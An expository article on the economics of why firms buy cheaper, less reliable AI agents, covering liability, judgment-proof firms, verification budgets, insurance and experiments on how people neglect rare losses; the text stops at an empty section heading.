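# Why organizations accept lower-quality AI agents when the remaining risk seems abstract

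## The choice between a cheaper agent and a better one

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as answering a customer or changing a database, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies and public bodies buy agents to do work that employees or older software used to do. The organization that puts an agent to work is its deployer, and the company that builds or sells it is its developer or vendor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring agents, makes the same distinction.

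A deployer usually has several agents to choose from. In the simplest case, it chooses between a cheaper agent, which costs less per task, and a better agent, which fails less often. It can make up for some failures through verification, which means checking an agent's work before or after it takes effect. Verification costs money and misses some failures, so some chance of loss always remains. The likelihood and size of that loss make up the residual risk. Part of it falls on the deployer, as when an agent deletes the firm's own records. The rest is third-party loss, which falls on someone else, such as a customer or a person claiming a benefit.

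Deployers sometimes choose the cheaper agent even where its extra failures cost more than it saves. They may misperceive the risk, in which case better information can help. They may also see the risk correctly but know that much of the loss will fall on others. Better information does little then, and the remedy has to shift the loss back to the deployer. It is also possible that the outside observer has miscalculated and the purchase is a sound trade of quality for cost, which needs no remedy.

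### What makes a risk abstract

A risk is abstract when the decision-maker knows about it but has not experienced it, cannot easily picture it, or does not see it in a budget. The worst agent failures tend to be abstract for several of these reasons at once.

Serious agent failures are rare, and their consequences come late. An event with a 3% chance each year happens about once in 33 years, and a manager who holds a post for five years has an 86% chance of never seeing one, but the vendor's invoice arrives every month. A customer who acts on an agent's wrong advice may not discover the error until much later, and a lawsuit takes longer still. By then, the person who chose the agent may have another job.

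A wrong answer to a customer, unlike a broken machine on a production line, may not disrupt the deployer's operations. It costs the deployer money only if the customer notices the error, complains and wins a legal claim. When thousands of people each lose a little, few of them have reason to go that far, and the deployer may never learn of the losses.

Finally, the remaining risk has no budget line by default. Companies in many countries prepare their accounts under the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*. A firm may record a provision, which is a liability of uncertain size or date, only if a past event has created an obligation, payment is more likely than not, and the firm can estimate the amount. A firm records nothing when it buys an agent because nothing has gone wrong yet. After a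 failure, it still records nothing if it expects not to have to pay, and if the chance of paying is remote, it need not mention the matter in the notes. The standard treats many similar small obligations as a group, so a firm that owes thousands of small refunds does have to record them. The accounts therefore include frequent small failures but usually omit rare large ones. The standard covers only published accounts, so a firm can still put an expected loss into its internal budget, though someone has to argue for including it.

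A manager who pays extra for a better agent has little to gain, because the problems it prevents never happen. Research on factory methods and product development found people in the same position long before AI agents. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), a study of why improvement programs fail, takes its title from an interviewee's remark. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* adds that companies reward the people who put out fires over those who prevent them.

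### A worked example

Suppose a firm handles 200,000 customer requests a year. The better agent costs $1.50 a request, or $300,000 a year. The cheaper agent costs $0.90, or $180,000, which saves $120,000. Vendors charge similar prices. *AI Customer Service Pricing Models Compared*, a page published by the vendor Fin, lists $0.99 for each conversation that Fin's agent resolves and $2 per conversation for a rival product, Salesforce's Agentforce.

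Either agent may make a mistake serious enough to support a $10 million claim against the firm. For illustration, the yearly chance is 1% with the better agent and 3% with the cheaper one. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the claim, is then $100,000 a year with the better agent and $300,000 with the cheaper one. The cheaper agent saves $120,000 a year but adds $200,000 of expected loss. Including expected loss, the better agent costs $400,000 a year and the cheaper one $480,000, so a firm that bears the whole loss and knows the chances should buy the better agent.

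Because the chance of a claim differs by two percentage points, the $120,000 saving covers the added risk only if the claim is smaller than $6 million. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) similarly computes the liability at which a more elaborate agent set-up, with added planning and checks on what the agent releases, breaks even against a minimal one. Every elaborate set-up recovered its extra computing cost at every liability level studied. The calculation left out the costs of writing plans, maintenance and human review, which a deployer would also have to pay.

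### How the firm still picks the cheaper agent

The manager treats both the one percent and the three percent chance as zero, compares only $1.50 with $0.90, and concludes that the cheaper agent saves $120,000. Psychologists call the probability below which people reason this way a threshold of concern, and experiments have tested it. Even a manager who doesn't round the chances to zero will choose the cheaper agent if they believe the two chances differ by less than 1.2 percentage points.

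It is easy to hold that belief honestly. Spread over 200,000 requests, a 3% yearly chance of disaster is one disastrous request in about 6.7 million, and a 1% chance is one in 20 million. A trial of 10,000 requests will almost certainly show no disaster with either agent. Published test scores are a weak substitute. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that had hazards added, and the five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked fifth on the clean tasks, ranked first on the versions with hazards. Results also vary between attempts. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), agents did a day's work in a simulated office three times, and the best agent solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times.

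Price is not a reliable guide either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that the smaller ones were often at least as consistent from run to run as the larger ones, although the larger ones were generally better at judging their own confidence and keeping within rules. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Deployers who compare average scores can miss that risk. A firm can therefore misjudge the risk in either direction, and some firms probably pay extra for a "better" agent that is no safer in their own setting.

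**The firm has only $4 million to lose.** Its manager now knows the chances exactly. But a $10 million claim would bankrupt the firm, and the claimants would go without the other $6 million. The firm's own added expected loss is therefore two percent of $4 million, or $80,000, which is less than the saving. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so it can ignore part of the expected loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the case of a person with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The other $120,000 of added expected loss in the example is third-party loss, which falls on the firm's customers, who chose neither agent.

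So far the example has assumed that every $10 million mistake leads to a claim. If victims sue in only one case out of three, the firm's added loss falls from $200,000 to about $67,000, and the firm again saves money by choosing the cheaper agent. It would choose the better agent only if victims sued in more than 60% of cases.

One in three may be too high. *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023* (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024) covers 10,324 adults in England and Wales. Of those with a legal problem, 5% went to a court or tribunal, and 70% of those with a consumer problem relied on self-help alone. The Ministry of Justice's summary of the same data, *Legal Problem & Resolution Survey 2023*, puts the share who used any formal process, including an ombudsman or mediation, at 12%. In medicine, the UK National Audit Office estimated that 4% of harmed patients bring a negligence claim,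 a figure that *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim* repeats. Most of the problems in the survey were small, though, and people often stayed out of court because they thought the matter trivial. Someone who has lost millions is much more likely to find a lawyer. The low rates are more relevant when an agent makes the same modest error with thousands of people, so that the harm totals $10 million but no single victim has much to sue for.

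Insurance can have the same effect as thin assets. If a liability policy pays the whole claim and the premium is the same for both agents, the firm loses nothing extra by choosing the cheaper one. Taking less care because someone else will pay is called moral hazard. If the premium were $200,000 higher with the cheaper agent, the firm would again bear the full added loss, but an insurer can charge that premium only if it knows which agent the firm uses. Insurers often don't know, because much of today's cover is silent, meaning that the policy may pay for AI losses because it neither mentions nor excludes them. Affirmative cover explicitly promises to pay for AI losses, which gives the insurer a reason to ask which agent the firm uses.

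*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) bases the cost of an AI failure to a firm on four factors: its probability, its size, how visible the error is, and how far others hold the organization responsible. The first two determine the total loss, and the last two determine how much of it the firm bears. When the firm bears little of the loss, it has less reason to check an agent's work as well as less reason to choose a better agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues with a formal model that spending on verification shrinks toward the minimum as liability nears zero.

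### When the cheaper agent is the right choice

If the cheaper agent instead costs $0.25 a request, it saves $250,000 a year. The added expected loss is still $200,000, so the cheaper agent comes out $50,000 ahead. Choosing it is not a misjudgment, and the calculation includes the whole loss, whoever bears it. A firm that a $10 million claim would ruin might still pay for the better agent, as people pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fire. A firm that could absorb the claim would waste money by paying $1.50 a request.

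Human review can also change which agent costs less overall. At the earlier price of $0.90, if $100,000 a year of review cuts the chance of a claim from 3% to 1%, the cheaper agent with review costs $380,000 in all, against $400,000 for the better agent without it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that the same model creates different losses with different customers and tasks, and that human review is worth its cost only where the expected loss is large enough. An agent can therefore be poor value for approving insurance claims but good value for resetting passwords.

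| Situation | Saving per year | Added loss the firm counts | Firm buys | Lower total cost, all losses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the chances, bears the whole loss | $120,000 | $200,000 | Better agent | Better agent |
| Treats both chances as zero | $120,000 | $0 | Cheaper agent | Better agent |
| Has only $4 million to lose | $120,000 | $80,000 | Cheaper agent | Better agent |
| Faces one claim in three | $120,000 | about $67,000 | Cheaper agent | Better agent |
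| Pays $0.25 a request for the cheaper agent | $250,000 | $200,000 | Cheaper agent | Cheaper agent |

The four firms that buy the cheaper agent look alike from outside. Each year about three in a hundred firms of every kind will suffer the disaster, including those that chose well, and newspapers will describe them all as companies that cut corners. A bad outcome alone therefore does not show that a firm misperceived the risk. Most firms that chose badly will go years without a claim, so a good outcome does not show sound judgment either.

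The cases differ in how the firm would respond to a change. If the manager who assumed zero learned the true chances, the firm would switch to the better agent. The firm with $4 million already knew them, so it would keep the cheaper one. Doubling the claim to $20 million would change neither firm's choice, because the manager would still multiply it by zero and the firm with $4 million cannot pay even the first $10 million. The firm that faces one claim in three would switch, because its added loss would rise to about $133,000, more than it saves with the cheaper agent. To tell the explanations apart in a real case, an investigator needs to know what the firm believed when it bought the agent, what it stood to lose, and whether it expected its victims to sue.

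### The errors of the people the agent replaces

A fair comparison also includes the failures of whoever did the work before. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same simulated workdays as the agents. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, such as knowing what it had no right to promise or share, where it did no better. The agents still made mistakes, passing on average 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the checks that depended on dealing with other people. Within that second group, they passed 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion and fairness.

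Real customer service has a high error rate. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment conducted in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In 43% of the 680,676 chats, the customer contacted the company again about the same issue within a week. Giving workers an AI agent to supervise shortened chats and barely changed the rate of repeat contacts, but customers gave lower ratings to the chats the agent was eligible to handle.

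These baseline errors matter when the firm decides whether to automate at all, but not when it chooses between two agents, because either one would replace the same people. If the firm's staff had posed a 4% yearly risk of the $10 million claim, even the cheaper agent would have made its customers safer, and the better agent would still have been worth the extra $120,000.

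## Economic models of when the cheaper agent gets chosen

Economists have built several models in which a firm knows its risks exactly and still buys the cheaper agent, as the firm with only $4 million to lose did in the worked example. Each model derives what a profit-seeking firm would do under certain assumptions, and none of the results come from data on firms that use AI agents. The models are useful because they describe a fully informed firm in enough detail to compare it with real ones.

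### Firms with too little to lose

Shavell models a party that might cause an accident and can make one less likely by taking care. Let x be the amount of care, measured by its cost, p(x) the chance of an accident and H the harm. Each extra dollar of care lowers the chance by a little less than the dollar before it. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x)H. It is lowest when the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

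−p′(x)H = 1

Here −p′(x) is how much one more dollar of care lowers the chance of an accident. Shavell calls the solution the efficient level of care.

Now suppose the firm owns assets y, worth less than H, and must pay for any harm it causes, careless or not. Lawyers call this rule strict liability. An accident then costs the firm only y. If it cares only about its average return, it minimizes x + p(x)y and stops spending when

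−p′(x)y = 1

Since y is smaller than H, the firm stops spending on care earlier. Shavell proves that care rises with assets above some minimum, and that below it the firm takes no care, because even the first and most effective dollar spent on care saves it less than a dollar. The proof also covers firms that dislike risk.

The worked example, in which $120,000 cut the yearly chance of a $10 million claim from 3% to 1%, can show how steep the fall is. Suppose the firm can buy any amount of care at this rate, with every $120,000 dividing the chance by three.

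| Firm's assets | Yearly spending on care | Remaining chance of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $110,000 | 1.1% |
| $8 million | $86,000 | 1.4% |
| $6 million | $55,000 | 1.8% |
| $4 million | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| $3.6 million or less | $0 | 3.0% |

Care falls much faster than assets do. A firm that could pay 40% of the claim spends about 9% of the efficient amount.

The result is weaker under a negligence rule, which makes the firm pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires $110,000 of care. The firm with $4 million can spend that and owe nothing, or spend $10,000 and face an expected loss of about $109,000. Meeting the standard is cheaper, so the firm takes full care. In this example, so does every firm with more than about $3.7 million. Shavell shows that, in general, firms under a negligence rule start to take efficient care while their assets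 are still smaller than the harm. This requires the firm to know the standard in advance and a court to be able to tell whether the firm met it. That is probably harder when taking care means choosing one AI agent over another than when it means putting a guard on a machine.

The economist Beard objected in 1990 that a nearly bankrupt firm might take too much care, because the money it spends would otherwise go to its victims in a bankruptcy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, repeats Shavell's reply that this effect matters less when accidents are rarer. If the chance of a ruinous claim is 3%, a dollar spent on care costs the firm about 97 cents on average, so its incentive changes little.

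Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes on a risky activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, a deployer might automate a task it should have left to people, whichever agent it buys. Shavell (2005) makes the same point about individuals and expects many, but not all, of the conclusions to apply to firms. A firm with limited assets also has little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay.

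### Firms that are running out of money

In Shavell's model a firm can lose only what it owns today. But when a firm goes bankrupt, its owners also lose the profits it would have made later. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added those future profits to the model in 2017. In their version, which Trout describes in detail, a firm can fail because of ordinary poor profits as well as a lawsuit. Spending on care makes failure from a lawsuit less likely and failure from poor profits more likely.

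If the firm with $4 million in assets also has future profits worth $12 million, a ruinous lawsuit would cost its owners $16 million, which is more than the $10 million harm. By a rough calculation, the firm would then spend about $162,000 a year on care if it is otherwise healthy, well above the efficient $110,000. So a profitable firm with few assets may be very careful.

Suppose that cash is short, and that each $100,000 spent on care raises the firm's chance of failing by five percentage points. Spending $100,000 then costs the owners $700,000, because the added 5% chance of losing $12 million is an expected loss of $600,000. Each dollar of care therefore costs them $7, while even the first dollar saves them only $4.39 in expected lawsuit losses. So the owners spend nothing on care, whereas the firm with $4 million in Shavell's model spent $10,000.

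Evans and Gilpatric reach the same two conclusions in general form. A company can take more care than is efficient when its main danger is a lawsuit, but when its main danger is low profit, it takes less care than is efficient and less than thin assets alone would lead it to take. A company that buys an agent because it urgently needs to cut costs is in the second position, and it may be the most likely to buy the cheaper agent.

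Evans and Gilpatric's model has two limits when applied to agents. They had pollution in mind, where care is purely a cost, but Trout points out that a safer product can also sell better, so care might raise profits when the people at risk are customers. The model also assumes that profits cluster around one typical value. A firm betting everything on a launch will do either very well or very badly, so its care may rise and fall unevenly with its assets.

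### What a firm spends on checking an agent's work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models how much a firm spends on checking once it has put a given number of agents to work. The firm chooses a verification budget B to minimize

C(B) + ℓ(1−τ)(1−s_v(B))L_a

The symbols have these meanings:

- B is the most the firm will pay to check a task. If checking costs more than B, the task goes unchecked.
- C(B) is the firm's total spending on verification at that budget.
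- L_a is the amount of work the agents do.
- τ (tau) measures, from 0 to 1, how closely that work matches what people wanted, so 1−τ is the part that goes wrong.
- s_v(B) is the share of the agents' work that the firm can afford to verify, which grows with B.
- ℓ is the price the firm pays for each piece of work that is both wrong and unchecked. Fines, lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost reputation all add to it.

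The product (1−τ)(1−s_v(B))L_a is the amount of bad work that nobody catches. The firm pays ℓ for each unit, and others who are harmed bear the rest of the loss.

In the paper, the cost of checking a task is the checker's wage, multiplied by the time the result takes to become clear and divided by the checker's experience. A small checking budget therefore covers work that someone can judge in seconds, such as whether a reply answers the question. A firm that cuts this budget first stops checking work whose results take years to appear, which is also the work with the most abstract risks.

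To find the best budget, suppose the firm raises B by one dollar. Its spending rises by C′(B). The verified share rises by s_v′(B), which cuts the firm's bill for uncaught failures by ℓ(1−τ)L_a × s_v′(B). The firm should keep raising the budget until the two are equal:

C′(B) = ℓ(1−τ)L_a × s_v′(B)

This is the first-order condition. If ℓ falls, the right-hand side shrinks at every budget because each caught failure saves the firm less, while the cost on the left stays the same. The firm can restore equality only by cutting its budget to a level where an extra dollar of checking catches more failures. If ℓ falls far enough, even the first dollar of checking saves the firm less than a dollar, and the best budget is zero. Each uncaught failure does as much damage as before, but other people now pay for it.

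Two simple functions show where that happens. Let C(B) = B, so that B is just the yearly amount spent on checking, and let s_v(B) = 1−e^(−kB), so that each dollar verifies a little less than the one before. Write M for ℓ(1−τ)L_a, the firm's yearly bill if it checks nothing. The firm minimizes B + Me^(−kB), and the first-order condition becomes 1 = kMe^(−kB). Solving for B gives

B = ln(kM)/k

when kM is greater than 1. When kM is 1 or less, the best budget is zero. In terms of price, the firm checks nothing once ℓ falls to 1/(k(1−τ)L_a).

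Suppose the firm's agent handles 200,000 requests a year and gets 3% of them wrong, or 6,000 failures. Let k be 1/50,000, so that the first $50,000 of checking covers about 63% of the work. The last column gives the most this firm would pay for an agent that gets only 0.5% wrong.

| Price per uncaught failure (ℓ) | Best checking budget | Failures nobody catches | Most the firm would pay for the better agent |
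|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $89,600 | 1,000 | $89,600 |
| $25 | $54,900 | 2,000 | $79,900 |
| $10 | $9,100 | 5,000 | $49,100 |
| $5 | $0 | 6,000 | $25,000 |
| $0 | $0 | 6,000 | $0 |

The budget reaches zero at a price of $8.33, well before the firm becomes indifferent between the two agents. Suppose each failure does $50 of harm and the firm pays only $10 of it. Compared with checking as if it paid the full $50, the firm saves about $40,000 a year, while its customers lose an extra $160,000.

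Buying a better agent and checking a cheaper one are also substitutes. When each failure costs $50, the firm with the better agent does no checking and ends up with the same 1,000 uncaught failures as the firm that spends $89,600 checking the cheaper one. The fact that a company doesn't check its agent's work is therefore weak evidence of carelessness until one knows how good the agent is.

In the model, checking is more worthwhile for larger deployments. In the example, a firm with 40,000 requests that pays $25 per failure should check nothing, while the firm with 200,000 requests should spend $54,900 on checking. This result depends on the assumption that a given budget covers the same share of the work at any volume. That assumption fits automated tests, which cost about the same to write for a small firm as for a large one. If people read each reply, a larger firm needs more reviewers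 and most of the advantage disappears.

The paper only sketches this part of its argument, with a full treatment to follow. Its biggest simplification is probably using a single number, ℓ, to cover both a certain $10 refund and a tiny chance of a ruinous lawsuit, so rare disasters enter only through their average cost. Shavell's firm is a special case. If it can pay only $4 million of a $10 million claim, its ℓ is at most 40% of the harm.

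*Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds a reason for too little checking that doesn't depend on the harm a firm's own agents cause. When one deployer checks its agents carefully, it produces tools, precedents and knowledge that others can use. The deployer does all the work but gets only a small part of the benefit, so even a careful firm may check less than would be best for everyone. The paper also warns that when AI checks AI, a similar system may miss the same errors, in which case the measured share of verified work rises while the true quality falls. The firm then misjudges its risk, and misperception becomes part of the explanation.

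### When customers can leave

In the models so far, the firm takes care mainly because a court, an insurer or a regulator might make it pay. It can also lose money when customers stop buying. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, study a market of firms that use AI models to answer customers' questions. Each firm chooses a model and how hard to check its answers. Each model has a fee per question and a basic rate of hallucination, meaning a false answer or a false report of having done something. Customers see the model and the price but not the checking. A customer who receives a hallucinated answer notices it and leaves for good.

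A firm might promise to check and then skip it. Skipping saves the cost of the effort, c(e). It also raises the chance of a hallucination from h(e) to h₀, the model's basic rate, and each hallucination loses a customer. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

c(e) ≤ δ(h₀ − h(e))V

Here V is the value to the firm of all future profit from that customer. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a dollar in the next period is worth to the firm today. A firm that doesn't care about the future has a δ of zero, so the right-hand side is zero, the firm does no checking, and its customers get whatever the bare model provides.

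V has to be positive, so the price must exceed the firm's costs. At one level of effort in the paper's numerical example, the model costs 0.05 a question and hallucinates 20% of the time, and checking costs 0.125 and cuts the rate to about 10%. With δ at 0.95, customers can trust the firm to check only if it charges at least 0.36, about twice its cost of 0.175. At a lower price, the firm would lose too little profit when a customer left for checking to be worthwhile. If δ falls to 0.5, the required price rises to 1.54, which a customer with little at stake won't pay because the service is worth only about 0.75 to them. The market can support this level of effort only if δ is at least 0.73.

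Under these conditions the market works well without courts. Firms do more checking when more of their customers have a lot to lose, as in law and medicine. The customer mix also affects which model they buy. In the numerical example, a cheap model hallucinates 20% of the time, and a model that costs six times as much hallucinates 13% of the time. When fewer than about 26% of customers have a lot at stake, firms buy the cheap model and make up for it with extra checking. Above that share they buy the better one, and in both cases the trade-off between quality and cost is sound.

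However, the market keeps quality up only if buyers perceive the risk correctly, which is a demanding condition. They have to notice errors. If only one in ten does, skipping the checks puts a tenth as many customers at risk of leaving. They also have to notice soon, since a firm puts little weight on a customer it might lose in several years. Finally, they have to understand that a seller who charges less than 0.36 has no reason to check. A buyer who assumes that all answers are equally good will take the cheaper offer, and the honest seller will lose the sale.

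When a customer leaves, the firm also loses no more than the future profit it would have made from them. In the example, that profit is worth 1.31, while a high-stakes customer loses 10 from one wrong answer. The gap could be far wider for a disaster. If a client who brings in $2,000 of profit suffers a $10 million loss and leaves, the departure costs the firm only $2,000.

None of this protects people who aren't customers. V contains only profit from the person who pays, and the condition for checking doesn't include anyone else's loss. Someone whose benefit claim an agent wrongly rejects can't take their business elsewhere, because the agency isn't selling them anything. Neither can a job applicant whom an employer's agent screens out, or a writer whose work an agent copies. Trout makes the same distinction in a review of accident economics: market forces support or even replace liability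 when the victims are customers, but protecting outsiders depends mostly on liability. Trout also reports that a firm's reputation protects customers less well as competition increases. Iyidogan and Ozkes avoid that problem by assuming that buyers understand why a trustworthy price includes a profit.

### How to tell these firms from firms that misjudge the risk

In Shavell's model, a firm's care depends on its assets, whereas a manager who treats a rare loss as zero does so whatever the firm owns. If the model is right, then among firms that use similar agents and face the same strict liability, those with limited assets should knowingly choose the cheaper agent more often. Comparing rich and poor firms isn't enough to separate the two explanations, because rich firms may also employ better risk analysts. A change in the law would be a better test. If a negligence rule with a clear standard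 replaced strict liability, the model implies that firms with moderately limited assets should take more care even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

Evans and Gilpatric's model implies that the same firm will take less care as its profits fall and more once it recovers. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, found that pattern in water pollution. About 350 US firms broke their permit limits roughly 50% more often as bankruptcy approached, then returned to their earlier rate soon after filing. It is hard to see why a firm's beliefs about pollution would follow its finances so closely. Compliance fell most among firms short of both capital and cash, so the evidence also fits Shavell's model.

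If the verification model is right, a rise in ℓ should increase spending on checking at firms that already knew how often their agents fail, but not at firms that treat the chance of failure as zero. Real changes in liability are harder to interpret because a new law also brings news coverage and legal advice, which might correct the second group's misperception at the same time. The best evidence would come from firms that had measured their agents' failure rates before the law changed.

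The repeated-purchase model implies that a firm will check its agent's work more carefully for regular customers than for one-time buyers or outsiders. Misperception could produce a similar gap, since a complaint from a regular customer is easier to picture than a stranger's loss. Misperception is a less likely explanation, though, if the firm has good records of harm to outsiders and still does nothing about it.

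The clearest sign that a firm misperceives risk would be that it neglects losses it would bear itself. If an agent deletes the firm's own records, the firm can't escape the loss because a victim fails to sue or a customer fails to notice. A firm with sound finances and accurate beliefs would count that loss in full and pay to prevent it whenever prevention was cheaper. Another sign would be that a firm tightens its checks after a competitor's failure that taught it nothing new, because a firm with accurate beliefs would already have accounted for the risk.

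## Experiments on how people treat rare and distant losses

In laboratory games, players usually bear the whole loss from the risks they take, so a player who turns down protection worth its price either misjudges the risk or doesn't much mind it. Most of these experiments use insurance, which resembles paying extra for a better agent because the buyer accepts a small, certain cost to guard against a large, unlikely loss.

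### Insurance games

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) reports a series of insurance games. In the best known, players considered six imaginary urns, each holding 1,000 red and blue balls. A player who drew a blue ball lost points unless they had bought insurance for one point. The rarest loss was 1,000 points, from an urn with one blue ball, and the most common was four points, from an urn with 250 blue balls. The average loss from every urn was one point, the same as the premium.

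Players bought more insurance as the losses became smaller and more likely. A player who cared only about the average outcome had no reason to prefer one policy over another, and a cautious player had the most reason to insure against the 1,000-point loss.

Slovic and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may have a threshold of concern, like the manager in the worked example who treated both the 1% and the 3% chance as zero. Alternatively, the pain of a loss may grow more slowly than the loss itself. Suppose it grows with the square root of the loss. The one-point premium then causes one unit of pain, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points causes only 0.03 units on average and a 1-in-4 chance of losing four points causes 0.5. Such a player would rather gamble in both cases, but more readily on the rare disaster. Restating the odds in a more striking way should sway people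 who have a threshold, but not people whose pain grows more slowly than the loss.

The urn game had no real stakes. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes a more realistic computer game in which players spent five hours running a farm. They chose crops, fertilizer and insurance for each year, and their earnings in the game determined their pay. They too tended to insure against likely small losses and reject insurance against unlikely large ones. Players said they thought of insurance as an investment, so a policy that never paid out seemed a waste of money.

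The same project interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, about half of whom had disaster insurance. Many had little idea of how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid after a disaster, so reliance on that aid doesn't explain why they went without insurance.

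### Different results when researchers repeated the test

Other researchers got different results with similar questions. In 1980, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker used money instead of points and found that people preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. Henri Loubergé and Jean-François Outreville found the same in 1994 when they asked the questions one at a time. When they grouped the questions, between 40% and 60% of subjects bought insurance against each risk, with no clear trend.

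In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil reviewed these studies and gave the six choices to 118 students in Vienna, expressing losses in money and the odds as the average number of losses per thousand. The insurance again cost exactly the average loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the urn game (points) | Loss in Vienna (money) | Vienna students who preferred insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
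| 5 in 1,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5 in 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

The ranking is the reverse of the one in the urn game, but 40% of the students still declined to insure against the largest loss at a price that gave the insurer no profit.

Theil pooled four groups from these experiments, with 491 subjects and more than 2,900 decisions, and concluded that people preferred to insure against small losses because of how the original game presented odds and losses. The comparison is weaker than it looks because only the original group played for points and only Theil's own group saw the odds as plain numbers. Other differences between the groups, such as country or decade, could have had the same effect.

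Economists who later ran the test with real money also found that people bought more insurance against rarer losses. Subjects first took a general knowledge quiz, in which all but one earned $60. They then decided, one draw at a time, whether to insure against a loss in each of 18 draws. At the end, one randomly chosen draw counted, and it could cost an uninsured player some or all of the $60. This design removed several weaknesses of the urn game, so it is better evidence on the average effect of probability, though it is weaker evidence about disasters because losing quiz winnings would not ruin anyone.

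### Some people pay nothing and others pay too much

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) also used real money, but let people name their own price. In the first experiment, subjects bid for insurance against a $4 loss with a chance of between 1% and 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected four cents. A second experiment kept the 1% chance but raised the loss to $40, and bids stayed split in this way through 50 rounds.

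An average hides such a split. The expected loss on the $40 risk was 40 cents. If half of a group bid nothing and the other half bid $2, the average bid would be $1, and the group would look too cautious even though half of it had no protection. Each view of rare risks can therefore be right about some people. This matters for a firm because only one or two people often choose its agent.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same split in a large-stakes insurance experiment, where many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were ambiguous, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. Nobody knows the exact odds of a serious agent failure, so a deployer who takes that uncertainty seriously might pay more for the better agent than they would if the odds were known.

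Not everyone neglects rare losses. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* reports an online experiment in which people chose hurricane insurance over several periods, knowing that the odds and the damage would stay the same. The choices of 63% of participants were consistent with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, though some of them may have used a different rule that led to the same choices.

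### The threshold of concern

People with a threshold of concern ignore events they judge too unlikely, without considering how bad those events would be. Kunreuther and Slovic's subjects often said they were not inclined to worry about unlikely hazards. The researchers call this understandable because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and would get nothing done if they worried about every remote danger.

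Small probabilities are also hard to interpret. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and asked how safe the plant was. Those told that the yearly risk was 1 in 100,000 gave much the same answers as those told it was 1 in 10 million. People could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones only when they had fairly rich context, including comparisons with familiar risks such as fatal car accidents. For the same reason, a manager who reads only that an agent has a 3% yearly chance of causing a $10 million claim may not know whether to be alarmed.

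*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) shows that a rational person could behave as if they had a threshold. In its model, people maximize expected utility, but finding out the true probability of a rare event takes money or effort. Someone who already suspects the probability is low may decide not to find out. The model in an earlier draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001), also includes the money or effort needed to learn about the insurance itself.

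The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the cheaper agent adds $200,000 a year in expected loss and a 95% chance that it adds nothing.

1. Without more information, the manager expects an added loss of 5% of $200,000, or $10,000. The saving is $120,000, so the manager buys the cheaper agent.
2. A test that revealed the truth would change the decision only if the agent turned out to be dangerous. Switching would then save the firm $200,000 − $120,000 = $80,000 a year.
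3. The manager thinks this has a 5% chance of happening, so the test is worth 5% of $80,000, or $4,000, in the first year.
4. If the test costs $20,000, the manager reasonably skips it.

At that cost, testing is worthwhile over one year only if the manager already thinks the agent has at least a 25% chance of being dangerous. A manager whose first estimate is lower never checks it, even if it is wrong.

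The remedy is to make the information cheaper. If a test costs $20,000 and is worth $4,000 to each of 1,000 firms, each firm is right to refuse to buy it alone. One test shared by all of them would be worth $4 million. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that insurers and state regulators can offset the cost of getting the information.

### Stating the odds over a longer period

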